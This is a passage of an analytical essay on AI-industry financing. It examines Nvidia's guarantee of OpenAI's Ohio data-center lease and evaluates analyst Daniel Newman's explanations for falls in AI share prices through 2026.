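Nvidia's $100 billion plan did not last. In February 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said it was "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). By July the two companies were instead discussing whether Nvidia would guarantee up to about $250 billion of obligations so that OpenAI could lease a data center. Hong (2026) reported in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* that Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day on first news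 of the talks, and that the companies signed in August with a cap of $105 billion.

The guarantee covers a campus in Pike County, Ohio. Under the terms set out in NVIDIA (2026), SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own the site and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia supports the credit for the land, power and buildings of the first 4.25 gigawatts, and the site will use only Nvidia's computing equipment. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Hong explains that if OpenAI defaults, Nvidia will cover certain lease and power payments and make up the value of parts of the finished infrastructure.

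The guarantee is closer to vendor financing than the 2025 plan was. Nvidia lends nothing, but it takes on part of the risk a lender would otherwise bear. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the first set of chips for the site would bring Nvidia about $170 billion in sales, and the guarantee could cost it up to 62% of that. Nvidia would owe money only if OpenAI stopped paying its bills, but it would then also lose a customer with existing and planned commitments for about 12 gigawatts of its equipment.

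Kress addressed the criticism on the August earnings call. "We know some will call this circular financing," she said. "We see it differently." She argued that the risk is limited because other customers could use the same equipment, and that the nearly $50 billion Nvidia had invested in leading AI labs was a small fraction of its expected free cash flow. Both points are reasonable while computing power is scarce, but in a glut, other customers would not want the equipment and Nvidia's cash flow would be falling.

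She also gave the most useful figure so far on how much of its own demand Nvidia supports. She said that roughly a quarter of its business in the following year would come from AI labs that it expects to support with its balance sheet. The rest would come from customers that have investment-grade credit or are backed by a company that does. That fits Newman's view that most demand does not depend on Nvidia's help. But the labs' share is still large for a company whose quarterly revenue had reached $96 billion, and the investment-grade customers include cloud companies that rent capacity to the same labs.

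Nvidia has extended similar support to smaller cloud companies. It promises to pay for part of a new data center's capacity, which reassures lenders, and in exchange it takes a share of the rental revenue above a minimum. "We get paid twice," Kress said, once for the hardware and again from the rent. If too few customers rent the capacity, Nvidia pays for the use of chips it has already counted as sales.

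### Who pays the rest

OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026, the largest private funding round in history. Even the show notes for The Six Five's *OpenAI's $122B Raise, Google's TurboQuant Shock, and NVIDIA's Infrastructure Endgame* (2026) said the round brought new scrutiny to how fast OpenAI was spending. The round would cover less than a third of the remaining $400 billion in the 10-gigawatt example.

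Lenders and other outside investors are meant to supply much of the remainder. In August 2026, Nvidia announced partnerships with six financial firms, including Blackstone and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. A month earlier, Securities and Exchange Commission staff had concluded that some data center debt falls outside the rules that require sponsors to keep part of the risk, Hong reported. Outside money weakens the argument that the deals are circular, since less of the cash starts with Nvidia, but it also exposes investors who never chose to own AI shares to losses in a failure.

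The deals among the original companies have become slightly less circular. According to the notes for the November 2, 2026 episode of The Six Five Pod (2026), Oracle had added Google's TPU chips and Cerebras processors to computing capacity that was mostly Nvidia's. Some of what OpenAI pays Oracle may therefore go to other chip makers. *The AI money loop* (Belshaw, 2026) reports that Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive ten days after the episode and that Kress took over temporarily. Nvidia's next leader will therefore decide how much further the company goes in supporting its customers.

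According to the same notes, capital structure (the mix of cash, debt and shares that funds a business) now limits expansion more than demand does. The notes are an unsigned summary, so the wording may not be Newman's. Kress described a similar problem in August, when she said the AI labs were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support.

Newman's supporters can read this as good news, because customers want more computing than anyone can finance. Critics can reply that demand counts only if the customer can pay, and that a lab with enough profit, or a convincing prospect of it, would not need its chip supplier to guarantee the rent. The first 800 megawatts of the Ohio campus are due to open in 2028, so its results will not settle the question soon.

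## Replies to skeptics when AI shares fell

Newman has never promised that AI shares would only go up. On The Six Five Pod in July 2025, he said that some popular shares were rising "way faster than they probably should" and had "a very likely possibility of a significant pullback". He made an exception for Nvidia, the leading chip company, which he thought was "different this time". He said banks and analysts expected Nvidia to keep its share of a market that would be worth almost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

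AI shares have since fallen several times. Newman's replies appear mostly in the show's episode notes, which summarize the hosts more often than quote them. He usually attributes a fall to something other than weak demand for AI, and often treats the lower prices as a chance to buy.

### Chip shares in June and July 2026

In early June 2026, Broadcom reported quarterly AI chip revenue of $10.8 billion, but its chief executive, Hock Tan, declined to raise the company's $100 billion AI chip target for the year. Broadcom's shares fell 13% before the market opened. Shares of CrowdStrike, which sells security software, fell 11% that week even though the company beat forecasts. They had already risen 64% since January.

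Newman did not read either fall as a warning about AI. Futurum Equities, his firm's stock-picking unit, had a price target of $600 for Broadcom, while several banks had targets in the $500s. He argued that businesses with secure, private data would keep needing products like CrowdStrike's whatever AI models could do. Doubts about capex had also grown after Alphabet announced plans to raise $80 billion by selling shares. Newman replied in the same episode that the investment was existential and that infrastructure companies had always spent money before they earned it. This explains why Alphabet might feel it has to spend, but a company can still lose money on an investment it has to make.

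Share prices recovered quickly. On Monday, June 8, the main index of chip shares rose 5%, with Intel up 12% and Marvell up 10%. According to The Six Five Pod's notes, Broadcom and CrowdStrike shares had regained all their losses.

Microsoft lost 23% of its value in the first half of the year, while Nvidia gained 7%. Moorhead blamed Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI, which he thought was losing momentum. In early July, Newman called the selling overdone and suggested that it might be a generational buying opportunity. At the end of the month, Microsoft reported what both hosts considered one of its strongest quarters of the AI boom, and its shares rebounded by more than 10%.

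That rebound came during a sharp swing in share prices across the sector. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had invested with borrowed money, had to sell its holdings to the trading firm Citadel. The hosts said disappointing results from the memory maker SK hynix had helped set off the selling. Debt can turn a modest fall in share prices into a large one. If a fund buys $100 of shares with $30 of its own money and $70 of debt, a 20% fall leaves it with $80 of shares and the same $70 of debt, so its own money shrinks from $30 to $10. Its lenders then want cash, so the fund sells shares, which pushes prices down further.

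Prices recovered fully within 24 hours. This episode best supports Newman's kind of explanation, because the seller had to sell regardless of its view of AI, and prices recovered as soon as it finished. But the episode also showed that some investors were buying AI shares with a lot of borrowed money, which is a common sign of a bubble.

### "End of AI" stories in September 2026

By September Newman had concluded from these episodes that markets consistently overreact to alarming stories about AI before reversing. The data software company Snowflake had gained 111% since an earlier sell-off in software shares, when investors feared that AI would replace such products. Newman compared this with the "DeepSeek moment" of January 2025, when a cheap Chinese model made investors doubt that AI would need so many chips.

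Chip shares fell on September 14 and 15 amid warnings about AI safety, in the week after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. A rally on September 17 reversed the fall. Newman described every "end of AI" story as a buying opportunity and argued that making models safer would take more training runs, and so more computing power. He may be right that each model would need more computing power, but a real slowdown would also mean fewer models, and he did not explain why the increase per model would outweigh that reduction.

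Newman's rule suffers from selection bias. The Snowflake and DeepSeek declines are memorable because prices recovered, and measuring a gain from the bottom makes it look better than it is. A share that falls by half and then rises 111% ends up less than 6% above where it started. An investor who followed the same rule with internet shares in the spring of 2000 would have bought near the top of the market.

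Newman gave a different explanation when Broadcom's shares fell again that month. The company had tripled its quarterly AI revenue to $16.7 billion and raised its forecast of AI revenue for fiscal 2028 to $230 billion. Newman said investors had wanted something closer to $300 billion. His explanation may be closer to the skeptics' argument than he intended, because it means investors had paid for more growth than Broadcom was willing to forecast.

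### October 2026 and the $10 trillion forecast

On Thursday, October 8, chip shares fell sharply after the Financial Times questioned whether OpenAI counts its revenue gross or net. If a customer pays $100 for OpenAI's models through a partner that keeps $20, gross revenue is $100 and net revenue is $80. The difference matters to chip companies because OpenAI has promised its suppliers far more money than it earns.

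Newman attributed much of the fall to algorithmic selling. He said that trading programs react to headlines from trusted publications, that each large sale sets off others, and that markets fall faster than they rise. He also named rising bond yields, pressure on prices from cheaper open models, and doubts about whether computing capacity reserved for one AI lab could serve another customer. Moorhead accused the newspaper of confusing revenue with annual recurring revenue, a projection from current sales, and was surprised that chip shares had not recovered by Friday.

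Newman listed algorithmic trading, rising bond yields and cheaper open models among the sources of volatility. Algorithmic trading can explain why prices fell so fast, but not why they would stay down. Higher yields and cheaper models can explain both, because they are reasons for AI shares to be worth less. When bond yields rise, future profits are worth less today. A profit of $100 ten years away is worth about $68 now at a yield of 4%, but about $61 at 5%, even if nothing about the company has changed. Cheaper open models could reduce what AI labs earn, and labs that earn less will struggle to pay for the capacity they have ordered.

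In the same episode, Newman forecast that Nvidia's market value would reach $10 trillion within a couple of years, after its shares had passed a record $240 that week. He complained that investors priced any possible mistake into Nvidia's shares while treating AMD as if nothing could go wrong.

A rise from $6 trillion to $10 trillion is a gain of 67%, or about 29% a year for two years. Nvidia would need to earn $500 billion a year to be worth $10 trillion at 20 times annual profit, or more than $830 billion at 12 times, roughly the multiple Cramer cited in November. Its most recent quarterly revenue, $115.8 billion, comes to about $463 billion a year before costs. Revenue had more than doubled in a year, so Newman's target is not absurd, but it requires much higher profits even if investors accept a higher multiple.

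Newman's record on such targets is good so far. Nvidia passed $5 trillion in the spring of 2026, sooner than he had thought realistic, and by late September AMD was close to a share price he had set for 2028. But these successes are weak evidence against a bubble, because optimistic targets also come true while a bubble is growing. The $10 trillion forecast is more useful than most of what he has said, because it has a number and a rough deadline in late 2028. The condition that Nvidia "keeps executing" is a weakness, since he could blame a miss on the company's management.

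Buying during the October fall did not pay off quickly. AI shares had peaked on October 6, two days before the Financial Times sell-off. By October 30 they were in their seventh-largest sell-off of the past two years, according to figures from the market analyst Jim Bianco cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI stocks just logged their 7th-worst two-year selloff* (2026). Long-term holders were still far ahead, because AI shares had risen more than 500% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the October peak.

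### The falls of November 2026

The next large fall came on November 5, when the S&P 500 lost 4.4% and the Nasdaq 5.5% because voters in the midterm elections had backed limits on data centers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that this put the Nasdaq in a correction, a fall of at least 10% from a recent high.

Newman had warned of this risk in the October 12 episode, saying that bipartisan anti-AI laws could slow the construction of data centers, which he considers critical to American economic growth. Limits on building would hurt Nvidia, which sells equipment for new sites, but could help the owners of existing data centers by keeping capacity scarce. A fall in AI shares over such limits is therefore weak evidence of a glut.

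The Six Five Pod's notes for its November 7 episode described one of the sharpest two-day market swings in recent memory and cited results from AMD, Arm and two smaller chip companies as signs that demand had not slowed. These notes are also unsigned, but Newman had made the same argument all year.

Two weeks later, share prices fell despite strong demand. In the week ending November 20, the Nasdaq fell 10%, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and its member companies lost more than $4 trillion in value. Friday's 5.28% fall wiped out the index's gains for the year, according to Digital Journal's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Nvidia fell 23% that week, although it had just reported that its revenue had more than doubled. A 23% fall from $6 trillion would leave a company worth $4.6 trillion, which would have to more than double to reach Newman's target.

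Some of Nvidia's loss came from Huang's resignation. The board reinstated him on Monday, November 23, and the shares soared. But Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, argues that one company's crisis cannot explain a fall across the whole market. He points to ten-year Treasury yields near 5%, a Federal Reserve that was still raising interest rates, and Anthropic's stock market debut, which tested how much investors would pay for an AI lab. The European Central Bank had also found that free cash flow had turned negative in 2026 at most American hyperscalers, so they depended more on lenders.

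Croucher thought investors were judging how companies pay for AI, not the technology. If so, Newman's usual reply doesn't address their concern. Full order books show that customers want chips, as Nvidia's results had just confirmed, but investors were worried about the cost of borrowing to buy them and whether profits would cover it.

### Price moves as evidence

A rebound does not disprove a bubble. The Nasdaq rallied several times during the dot-com crash and still lost nearly 80% of its value. If an index falls 40% and then rises 30%, and this happens three times, it loses more than half its value despite the rallies.

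A fall in share prices does not prove a bubble either. Prices dropped in April 2025 when President Trump announced his sweeping "Liberation Day" tariffs, but Newman pointed out that Nvidia's had doubled by July. Anyone who took the April fall as the end of the AI boom missed most of the gains that followed.

Newman interprets share prices inconsistently. When Nvidia reached $5 trillion, the notes summarizing his comments called its value a "market verdict" on scarce supply and visible demand. When prices fell in September and October, he attributed the declines to overreaction and algorithms. Both rises and falls mostly reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong.

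He is more careful about individual companies. In May 2026 he thought investors had reason to mark down Meta's shares, because the company was raising its capital spending without a clear source of revenue from business customers. In September he pointed out that small cloud companies among Dell's customers might have trouble financing their purchases. He accepts that a fall in share price can be evidence about one company, but he rarely draws the same conclusion about the AI sector.

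How long a fall lasts is better evidence of its cause than how large it is. Forced selling should reverse once the seller has finished, as it did within a day in July. The October fall did not reverse this way, which suggests that the algorithms Newman blames were at most a small part of the cause. Even a lasting fall leaves open whether the AI boom is a bubble until the companies' later earnings are known.

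### Looking five years ahead

Newman usually forecasts years ahead. In July 2025 he looked to the end of the decade, and in May 2026 he said that every estimate of the AI market up to 2030 was too low. Forecasting this far ahead can make a claim impossible to refute, since there is always more time for prices to recover.

Five years is a fair test of whether AI is a bubble if the forecaster fixes the starting date and says what result would count as failure. A five-year test would have identified the dot-com bubble, because someone who bought the Nasdaq at its peak in March 2000 was still down by more than half five years later. An investor quoted by Fortune (2025) warned that after earlier bubbles people had waited as long as 15 years just to recover their losses. For someone who bought AI shares at the October 2026 peak, the test would end in October 2031, but it would never end if the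 five years started again after each new fall.

Some investors and companies also cannot wait that long. An investor without debts can wait out a bad year, but Situational Awareness could not hold its shares through a bad week. A company that has borrowed to build data centers has to pay interest in the meantime, even if the demand Newman expects arrives only a few years late.

### What changed between 2025 and late 2026

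Newman's basic position has hardly changed. In July 2025 he distinguished Nvidia from overpriced quantum computing shares, and in May 2026 he was still contrasting Nvidia's "long safe journey" of growth with quantum and space shares that can double in a week. But he still sees froth in the market. When SpaceX joined the Nasdaq 100 index only 15 days after its shares began trading, he and his co-host both took the speed as a sign of it.

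In 2025 Newman told listeners that a significant pullback in some shares was very likely, but by September 2026 he was describing bad news about AI as a reason to buy. He now relies less on comparisons of valuation and more on the shortage of computing power. When the cloud company Nebius raised its prices by more than 20% in September, he took this as direct evidence that a shortage of supply was holding the industry back. The price rise is good evidence, and better than a share price, because customers were paying more for capacity they wanted to use.

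Newman has also become more open about risks to the AI labs. In September he said that one Fortune 100 company planned to cut its $200 million annual spending with Anthropic by about 75% by moving work to open models and its own devices. Newman concludes that models are a weak source of lasting profit and that computing power is a strong one. But the labs are among the largest buyers of computing power, and cheaper models often need less of it for the same task. If other large customers make similar cuts and total use does not grow enough to compensate, there would be a glut of computing power, which Newman has said could make the bubble real.
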